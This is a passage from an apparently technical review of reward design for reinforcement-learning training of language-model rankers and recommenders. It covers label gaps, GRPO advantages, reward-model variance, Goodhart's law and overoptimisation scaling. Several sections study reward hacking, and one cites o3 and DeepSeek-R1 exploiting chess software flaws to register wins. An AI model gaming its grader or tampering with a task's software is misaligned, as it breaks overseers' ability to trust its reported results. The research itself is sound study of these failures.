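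More variety isn't good in itself, since random recommendations would also be varied. But the collapse affected users as well as sellers. Among users whose next product was moderately popular, training on the full score lowered the hit rate by 9% to 56%, depending on the setting. On the beauty products, gains for other users hid this loss in the overall average. The second correction raised these users' hit rate to between 1.3 and 2.8 times its level under the full score.

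### Relevant documents without labels

Another weakness of all scores based on relevance labels is that the labels are incomplete, because nobody can read millions of passages for every query. For MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches that Microsoft released, annotators looked at a few passages from an existing search program and marked the useful ones. Developers who train on the collection usually treat all other passages as irrelevant.

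*Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) reports that 94% of nearly 7,000 MS MARCO test queries had only one known relevant passage, and none had more than four. Paid online workers compared the labelled passage with the top result from a modern ranking system and, when the two differed, chose the system's result more often. A system with a perfect reciprocal rank would always put the labelled passage first, so people would have liked its results less than those of a system with a lower score.

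The training data have the same problem. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o to look for relevant passages among those the training data treated as irrelevant. They found at least one in more than half of the MS MARCO examples, compared with about 6% for HotpotQA. *Rank1* (2025) describes a similar check in which DeepSeek-R1's judgments differed from 15% of the labels, even in the data the developers trusted most.

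What a policy learns from such labels depends on which relevant passages lack them. If two passages are equally good and chance decides which one is labelled, ranking either first has the same expected reward, so the missing labels add noise without favouring one kind of passage. But in MS MARCO, the annotators could label only passages that the old search program had shown them, so the missing labels are unlikely to be random.

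Suppose the old program favoured passages that repeat the words of the query. For a certain kind of query, there is one such passage and one clearer passage that people prefer, but the repetitive passage has the only label 80% of the time. The expected reciprocal ranks are:

Repetitive passage first, clearer one second: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Clearer passage first, repetitive one second: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

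The policy would learn the old program's preference for putting the repetitive passage first. If the test labels came from the same process, the score would rise as the policy learned this preference.

GRPO can also give a single wrong label a large effect. If 15 of 16 sampled lists put a better but unlabelled passage first, and one puts the labelled passage first, that one list is the only success under hit@1 and gets a very large advantage. The update then strongly favours it over the better ranking the model usually produces.

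Adding the missing labels improved results in ordinary supervised training. Thakur and colleagues trained two search models on the original data and on data with the overlooked passages relabelled as relevant. Relabelling raised average NDCG@10 over 16 test collections from 0.508 to 0.515 for a small model and from 0.504 to 0.518 for one with 7 billion parameters. Discarding every example that contained an overlooked passage did not help the small model, which scored 0.506.

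The small model's improvement came entirely from seven test collections unlike its training data, where its score rose from 0.425 to 0.445. On the other nine, its score fell by about 0.003 on average, possibly because some of those tests, like the original training data, leave relevant passages unlabelled, so a model loses points for ranking them highly. The larger model improved on both groups, so missing labels can't fully explain the drop.

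Incomplete labels can still be a sensible use of a limited labelling budget. *Impact of Shallow vs. Deep Relevance Judgments on BERT-based Reranking Models* (2025) compared two training sets of 5,000 judgements each from MS MARCO data, one with two judgements for each of 2,500 queries and the other with 100 for each of 50 queries. The model trained on 2,500 queries beat BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, while the model trained on 50 did significantly worse than BM25. Covering many kinds of query seems to have mattered more than finding every relevant passage for a few.

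A language model can reduce this trade-off by adding labels to existing queries, but the reward then depends on the accuracy of those labels. Thakur and colleagues compared models with human judgements on 670 query and passage pairs, and GPT-4o's labels matched the human judgements considerably more often than GPT-4o mini's did. Adding GPT-4o as a second check raised the small search model's score on the seven unfamiliar collections from 0.437 to 0.445.

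## How a list's score becomes a training signal

In GRPO, a list's score affects the model only through the list's advantage, which depends on the scores of the other lists sampled for the same prompt. A score can therefore reflect the target well but still provide little training signal, or push the model toward unintended behavior. Developers can address this in several ways, but most of them also change what training rewards.

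### Groups in which every list scores the same

If every list in a group has the same score, each score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. With hit@1, this happens when every list has the correct item first or when none does. If a model puts the correct gene first 5% of the time for a certain patient, there is a 44% chance that all 16 lists in a group miss. At a 1% success rate, the chance is 85%, so the hardest cases usually provide no training signal.

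Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, measured how often this happens in product recommendation. They sampled 16 products for each user, and all 16 received a reward of 0 if the user's actual next product was not among them. At the start of training on five Amazon datasets, the sample included that product for only 11% to 42% of prompts.

Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth, in *RLRank* (2026), call the problem a "zero-gradient deadlock". They trained small language models to rank documents, with rewards from a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a document together and scores the match. Training stalled on groups with identical rewards until they added partial credit. After that, a 1-billion-parameter model that ranked whole lists reached an NDCG@10 of 0.854 in 515 steps, about 3% of a full run. A 3-billion-parameter model that compared two documents at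 a time reached 76.1% accuracy on pairs after 396 steps. These two figures measure different tasks. Ranking the whole list takes less compute because it needs only one model call per query, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents.

Partial credit separates lists that tie under the original score, so it also adds a new preference. Suppose one list in a group of 16 has the correct gene in ninth place and the other 15 lack it. Hit@1 scores every list 0, so it gives no update. Under 1/rank, the one list scores only 0.11, but its advantage is about 3.9, the same as if it had ranked the gene first. This is useful if getting the gene into ninth place is a step towards getting it into first.

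An extra reward can do harm if it measures something other than success at the task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes how training collapsed when language-model agents received a frequent extra reward for correct predictions. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, the prediction reward alone determined the update, as the small bonus could in the RRCM recommender. The same recipe ran for 150 steps without collapsing under Proximal Policy Optimization, which does not scale its updates by the spread of rewards within a small group.

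Another option is to leave out prompts that produce no signal. In *REARANK*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reorder search results and removed passage sets with very low scores, many of which contained nothing relevant. Keeping those sets lowered NDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 0.7 to 1.0 points on three benchmarks, though some of that drop may be chance. Filtering also gives the model less practice on queries where the search went badly.

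### Which items earned the score

Even when two lists get different scores, the scores don't show which items caused the difference. *Reinforcement Learning To Rank With Coarse-grained Labels* (Xu, Tran and colleagues, 2022) tested four reinforcement learning methods that received one reward for a whole page of results. None beat conventional rankers trained with a label for every document. The page rewards came from the same labels, so the conventional rankers had more detailed information, but they also used different learning methods.

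GRPO gives every token in a list the same advantage, so an irrelevant item in a good list becomes more probable along with the relevant ones. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-GRPO*, change this for models that recommend films in conversation. A model writes its list from top to bottom, so an item can influence the items after it but not the ones before it. They therefore give the item at position k only the part of the discounted sum from that position to the end of the list, position N:

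DCG@k:N = relₖ/log₂(k + 1) + … + rel_N/log₂(N + 1)

The advantage then compares this number with the numbers for the same position in the other lists. Take a group of two lists with three films each:

| Position | List C | Sum from here | List D | Sum from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | 1.5 | Irrelevant | 0.631 |
| 2 | Irrelevant | 0.5 | Relevant | 0.631 |
| 3 | Relevant | 0.5 | Irrelevant | 0 |

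Ordinary GRPO compares the full sums, 1.5 and 0.631. All three films in List C get an advantage of +1 and all three in List D get −1, so the update favours List C's irrelevant second film over List D's relevant one. Rank-GRPO compares 0.5 with 0.631 at the second position, so it favours List D's relevant film instead.

The correction is incomplete because List C's second film still gets credit for the relevant film after it. If List D had no relevant films, List C's irrelevant second film would score 0.5 to List D's 0 and become more probable. A second version of Rank-GRPO avoids this by rewarding each film only for its own relevance.

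That version doesn't discount lower positions, so moving a relevant film from tenth place to first leaves the total reward unchanged. It can still teach the model a good order. A repeated film earns nothing, so the expected reward at each position is highest for the film most likely to be relevant among those not yet listed. Zhu and colleagues saw something like this in training, when relevant films first became more common low in the list and later moved up.

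They trained three models on about 383,000 Reddit conversations and tested them on nearly 11,000 others. Each model first learned to imitate lists built with the help of a larger model. The table gives NDCG@20:

| Model | Imitation only | Whole-list reward | Reward from each position on | Reward for each film alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0704 | 0.0945 | 0.1017 | 0.1079 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0819 | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | 0.1153 |
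| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0842 | 0.1170 | 0.1239 | 0.1283 |

The standard errors are between 0.0010 and 0.0025, so some of these gaps are uncertain, especially the one between the last two columns for the 1-billion-parameter model. But the three rewards rank in the same order for all three models. The reward for each film alone produced the highest NDCG and the whole-list reward produced the lowest, even though the whole-list reward is the closest of the three to NDCG. The imitation stage mattered more than either change to the reward. Without it, the smallest model reached only 0.0431, even with the best reward.

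### Scores relative to the starting order

Queries also differ in how high a score is possible. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 passages at random from the top 100 search results, so some sets contained more of the relevant passages than others. They compared three rewards based on NDCG@10. Suppose the passages start in an order that scores 0.30, the best possible order scores 0.50, and the model's order scores 0.45. The rewards are:

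Absolute score: 0.45

Improvement over the starting order: 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15

Share of the possible improvement: (0.45 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.75

| Ranking reward | TREC-DL | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.5 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| Absolute score | 70.9 | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| Improvement | 71.5 | 54.0 | 17.2 |
| Share of possible improvement | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to the variance and scale of the rewards, but this is hard to reconcile with the advantage formula. Every order in a group has the same starting score, so subtracting that score from the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. The difference of 0.5 to 0.8 points between the first two rewards is therefore probably variation between runs, unless the software standardised rewards across queries, which the paper's wording does not rule out. The third reward's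 lead over the second is no larger, at 0.5 to 0.6 points.

Dividing by the possible improvement would also cancel out if ranking were the whole reward. But the ranking score made up 80% of the total, and the model could earn 0.1 for using the required tags and 0.1 for writing the ranking in the right format. When the possible improvement is 0.2, raising NDCG by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the undivided reward, less than either format bonus. After division, it adds 0.4. The division therefore makes ranking matter more relative to format, especially when the starting order is already close to the best one.

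The paper also plots each reward during training. The absolute score levelled off after about 50 steps, the improvement levelled off at about 0.15, and the share rose to about 0.8 by step 100. The curves can show when each run stopped improving on its own reward, but their heights aren't comparable because the rewards use different scales. In the example above, one list scores 0.45, 0.15 and 0.75, so a curve at 0.15 and one at 0.75 could come from equally good models. Zhang and colleagues interpret a share of 0.8 as about 80% of the ideal quality, but by their formula it would be 80% of the possible improvement. The example list has 75% of the possible improvement and 90% of the best possible score. The benchmark results are a better comparison because they measure every model on one scale.

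### What dividing by the spread changes

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the scale of the reward irrelevant, but it can also remove the effect of the spacing between scores. Suppose 15 of 16 lists put the correct answer third, and the other is a gamble that either puts it first or leaves it out. Under reciprocal rank, the gamble has a higher expected score than the other lists whenever its chance of success is above 33%. After division, its advantage is +3.9 if it succeeds and −3.9 if it fails, whatever the size of the gain or loss, so its expected advantage is positive only when that chance is above 50%. The threshold would still be 50% if the other lists had the answer second or tenth, so in groups like this the choice between reciprocal rank and NDCG makes no difference.

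Forecasting has a similar problem. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters the best average score when they report the true probability. One such rule subtracts the squared error from 1. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a model forecasts 60% in one output and 80% in another. If the event happens, the 80% forecast scores 0.12 more, and if it doesn't, it scores 0.28 less. The two forecasts have equal average scores (0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28), as they should, because both are 10 points off. But dividing by the spread of the scores turns both gaps into differences in advantage of the same size. The 80% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

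*AlphaBet* (2026) reports this effect in a model trained to forecast events. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme, and its scores worsened under both the proper scoring rule used in training and a second one. Its accuracy, the share of questions on which its top answer was correct, stayed about the same, so a team that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

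Some methods discard the spacing between rewards on purpose. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the order of the rewards within a group and reports faster training than GRPO on summarisation, instruction following and chat. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains a reward model to rank the outputs in a group directly, partly because a right-or-wrong grader often gives them all the same score. Discarding the spacing makes sense when the rewards come from a reward model and their spacing has no clear meaning, but it loses useful information when a practitioner has chosen the spacing to reflect how much worse second place is than first.

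### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

Reward models can also produce near-ties, which accuracy, the usual test of their quality, doesn't detect. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training speed depends on a second property, *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards for outputs that the policy produces for a prompt.

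Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three answers, whose true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. The first model puts every pair in the right order, but its rewards barely differ. The policy will therefore move away from the worst answer much faster when trained with the second model, even though that model puts the best two answers in the wrong order.

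Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3, if other conditions stay the same. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. This is because when rewards are nearly equal, changing the probabilities of the outputs hardly changes the average reward, so each update is small. The proof also shows that the updates can't grow quickly.

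For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. A reward model that gets almost every pair wrong can still train the policy quickly if it gives one good output a much higher reward than the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the same reward model might clearly separate one policy's outputs but give another's almost equal rewards.

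In the main experiment, the researchers used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human judgement as the true score. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by moving the true score's rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all six on the same overall scale, then used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model.

The sixth reward model had an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.111. The five trained ones had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own outputs and variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The true score rose much more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true score, which had a variance of 0.256, but the imperfect models stopped helping sooner.

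Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in the true score after one pass, and accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated at −0.28. An average of the two had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative figure does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful, because there were only six models and the researchers built one to be accurate but slow. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own reward the most for every policy, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in the true score.

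Multiplying all the rewards by a constant raises their variance, but it also amplifies the noise from estimating updates with a few samples, and it made no difference in preliminary tests. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would produce the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. Evenly squeezed rewards may therefore do less harm under GRPO, unless the grader is noisy, since the division amplifies that noise too. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, but their main experiment used RLOO, which doesn't do this division.

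Variance matters only for training. When a reward model is used to pick the best of several finished outputs, only its ranking of them matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Training on one metric to improve another

Search researchers had already debated whether to train on the metric they would use for testing. According to *The whens and hows of learning to rank for web search*, Donmez and colleagues found in 2009 that training on the test metric gave the best results when there was enough training data. A year later, Yilmaz and Robertson objected that there may not always be enough data.

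One argument is that a metric uses only some of the information in the labels. Suppose one system puts five relevant documents at positions 1, 2, 11, 12 and 13, and another puts them at 8, 9, 18, 19 and 20. Both have a precision@10 of 0.2, so training on that metric can't favour the first system. Training on average precision can, because the first system scores 0.60 and the second 0.19. The second system's tendency to rank irrelevant documents above relevant ones could easily lower its precision@10 on new queries.

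Yilmaz and Robertson tested this on data from a commercial search engine, using small neural networks that ranked documents by up to 382 numerical features. Training on average precision gave better precision@10 on new queries than training on precision@10 itself, and training on NDCG for the whole list gave better NDCG@10 than training on NDCG@10. With all 382 features, the advantage remained even with 30,000 training queries. With only two features, the difference was not significant, presumably because such a simple model can be trained with little information.

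These networks were far simpler than language models, and the training method adjusted individual document scores instead of sampling whole lists. The argument also depends on the same changes improving each metric. This is usually true of precision@10 and average precision, since both can rise when a relevant document moves above an irrelevant one. For an ambiguous query such as "Trojan horse", a metric that rewards every relevant page provides more information than one that rewards only the first, but it can train the model to keep returning pages about the most likely meaning.

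A training score can therefore reasonably differ from the evaluation score, but each difference requires a check on what it might harm. Giving partial credit requires a separate check on first place, and dividing rewards by their spread requires checking whether the model has become too bold or too cautious.

Chen and colleagues found that GRPO can improve a recommender's top ten results while making its longer list worse. On office products, GRPO raised NDCG@10 from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of users whose next product was in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. That share also fell on the other four datasets, by between 0.04 and 1.5 points. The decline matters because recommenders often pass hundreds of products to a second program for final ranking, and developers miss it when they report only the top ten, as they mostly do.

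The drop in hit rate came from the sampled updates, not the objective. Chen and colleagues prove that maximising the objective exactly, including the KL penalty, could not lower the expected hit rate at any depth. When a user's next product is in the sample, the other 15 products get negative advantages, even though many are plausible choices that similar users later buy. When the next product isn't in the sample, nothing raises its probability again. Removing the negative advantages eliminated the drop but also the gain at the top of the list, and keeping only the negative advantages made the drop at least three times as large.

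To fix this, the researchers added a term to the training objective that preserves the original model's order for products outside the sample. On office products, the term recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost in the top 500. NDCG@10 was about the same with and without it, so a team that looked only at the top ten would have seen no reason to add it.

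## Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

In Chen and colleagues' recommender, training improved the part of the list that the reward covered and damaged the rest. Training can also damage the quality that the reward is meant to measure. That quality improves at first, then gets worse while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call training past that point *overoptimisation*.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The more familiar version of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, dates from the 1990s. Neither version explains why the collapse happens or how much optimisation it takes. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *The Problem with Metrics is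 a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

### Four mechanisms

*Regressional Goodhart* happens when the proxy equals the target plus noise, so that selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. Suppose a program scores documents by their usefulness plus a random error, and the two vary equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what to expect if both are normally distributed and independent. The share of a document's lead in score that reflects real usefulness is

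Var(usefulness) / (Var(usefulness) + Var(error))

which is one half in this case. A document that scores 4 points above average is therefore only 2 points more useful on average. The top document disappoints, but it is still a better bet than one with a lower score, so this kind of noise can't by itself make results worse.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where the proxy and the target were correlated. An ordinary web page that contains a query's words three times is probably more relevant than one that contains them once, but a page that repeats them three hundred times is probably spam.

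In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the target are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. A model that has learned a lot about a disease might both rank its genes correctly and write more about them. Long explanations would then tend to come with correct lists, but rewarding length would lengthen the explanations without improving the lists.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. If a search engine ranks pages by how many other pages link to them, site owners can buy links. The model in training can also do this by tampering with its grader. Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested in 2022 were too weak for that, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which two newer models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to beat a chess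 engine and often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

### How a rare output takes over

Extremal Goodhart is the main suspect when results first improve and then decline, and a very small example can reproduce that pattern. If training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty (β times the KL divergence from the starting model), the best possible policy is

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

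where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from a balancing argument. At the best policy, reward − β × log(new probability/starting probability) must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the objective.

A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens optimisation. If one output's reward is 0.02 higher than another's, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the other by 1.2 when β is 0.1, but by 55 when β is 0.005.

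*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Quality makes up 60% of the reward, and a feature unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone, makes up the other 40%.

| Output | Starting probability | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
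| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst output and has the highest reward, but the starting model rarely produces it. The best policy for each value of β is:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

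Mild optimisation mostly replaces B with A, because A's lead over B (0.14) is much larger than C's lead over A (0.02). Once B is gone, only replacing A with C can raise the reward further. Average quality peaks at about 0.86, when β is near 0.035. It drops below its starting level when β is less than about 0.008, and approaches 0.4 as the penalty vanishes.

A routine check of the grader would not have revealed the problem. On the starting model's outputs, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, which most teams would be happy with. C hardly affects that figure because it makes up only 2% of the outputs. Training then makes C the majority, so the correlation measured on the starting model no longer describes what the model produces.

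### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

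They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score to zero at the start. These curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

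The constant a sets the early gains, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at distance d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the distance and the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same data made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially.

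Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy's flaws. The comparison covered only two sizes, though, so it is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

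Adding a KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

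The experiment's biggest weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy. If it shared a flaw with the smaller models, such as a bias towards long answers, the experiment would record the results of that flaw as real improvement and understate how far the answers had drifted from what people wanted.

### What later studies added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. When fitted to the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which many people suspect causes much of the decline, did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

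Replacing the reward model during training helps, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a later study in which retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimisation, but each round brought a smaller gain. The survey also reports that reward models which reason before giving a score do better on validation tests than those which don't, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when the models are used for training.

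Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even a perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks chasing the proxy's errors.

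To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while √M and M fitted much worse. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the broad result that each modest improvement requires several times as much data. The pattern held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Their proof also assumes that the answers' qualities are independent, which is unlikely for answers that resemble each other.

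### When a proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. The paper proves that this condition is extremely strict when the policy can be any probability distribution over outputs. A proxy can then be unhackable only if it puts all policies in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant.

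Suppose reciprocal rank is the true reward and hit@1 is the proxy. A policy that always puts the correct gene second scores 0.5 on reciprocal rank and 0 on hit@1. A policy that puts the gene first 40% of the time and otherwise leaves it out scores 0.4 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, even though both metrics are highest when the gene always comes first.

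The result changes when fewer policies are possible. If the model can only always rank the gene first, always rank it second or always leave it out of the list, no change that raises hit@1 lowers reciprocal rank. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist when the set of policies is finite. Their main theorem therefore shows that a harmful change exists among all possible policies, but not that training from a particular starting model will find it.

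*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, usually the starting model. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. In Gans's example, the *Correlated Proxies* definition would apply to the policy with β = 0.005, because its quality of 0.55 is below the starting model's 0.74. It would not apply to the policy with β = 0.01, which is past the peak but still better than the starting model.

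This approach also gives a guarantee. If r is the correlation on the reference policy's outputs, then

gain in quality/σ_quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in reward/σ_reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The χ² divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved: it is the sum of (new probability)²/(starting probability) over all outputs, minus 1. The reasoning is that the reward consists of a part that follows quality and a remainder that doesn't correlate with it, and χ² limits how much of the gain can come from the remainder. Applied to Gans's example, the bound is almost exact:

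| β | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed quality | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 | 23 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

From the top row to the bottom, the KL divergence rises about 12-fold and χ² about 64-fold. χ² increases much more than KL when a rare output becomes common, which is what causes the damage here. *Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends penalising χ² instead of KL. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the strength of the penalty should be σ_reward × √(1 − r²), so the policy should stay closer to the reference policy when the correlation is weaker.

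The correlation r is hard to estimate. If a team measured it by rating 20 outputs from Gans's starting model, there would be a 67% chance that none was C. The team would then see only A and B, which give a correlation of 1, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if a grader occasionally makes enormous errors. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if large ones become rare more slowly than an exponential curve falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

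Suppose the chance that an output's reward exceeds t is 1/t². Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs raises the average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs gives the same increase at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Almost all of the outputs are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes even though the average reward rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

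*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how thick the tails of the distributions are. The effect is weak when the metric's errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse results among the highest-scoring outputs.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for signs of heavy tails. The rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score too highly. A policy that produced the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would have increased the average reward by only about 0.02, at the very high KL divergence of 13. Their theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and they think ordinary training is more likely to reach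 other policies.

Ranking metrics can't exceed 1, so they can't have the heavy tails that cause this failure. But optimising a bounded reward can still reduce quality. In Gans's example, quality fell by a quarter even though all the rewards were below 1.

### Errors among the best outputs

As training makes bad outputs rarer, the grader's mistakes about them matter less and its mistakes about good outputs matter more. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of this effect. It assumes the starting model's outputs are spread evenly over a quality scale from 0 to 1, and that the grader's scores have the same spread but may put the outputs in the wrong order. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and an output with score u gets a weight proportional to exp(u/β). When β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of outputs receives 63% of the probability, and the lowest-scoring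 tenth receives less than 0.01%.

Their formula makes it possible to compare a perfect grader with one that reverses the order of the better half of outputs and one that reverses the order of the worse half. Average quality starts at 0.5 and becomes:

| β | Perfect grader | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
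| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Both faulty graders make the same number of mistakes and perform about equally well under mild optimisation. Under strong optimisation, the grader that is wrong about the worse half performs as well as a perfect one, while the other loses nearly all of the improvement. According to Zhang and colleagues, a grader that correctly orders only the top 10% of outputs can achieve close to the best possible results under moderate optimisation.

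This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward model can work well for training even if it ranks the two best answers in the wrong order. Their result concerns how fast training moves away from bad answers. The order of the best answers matters later, when few bad ones remain.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve graders at the top of the scale. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using rubrics (lists of criteria with weights) as graders. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and then refined it by comparing two answers and adding criteria that told them apart. In some versions both answers came from a fairly good model, and in others from a very good one. The fullest version used four pairs of very good answers from a varied group of models. On medical questions, the results were:

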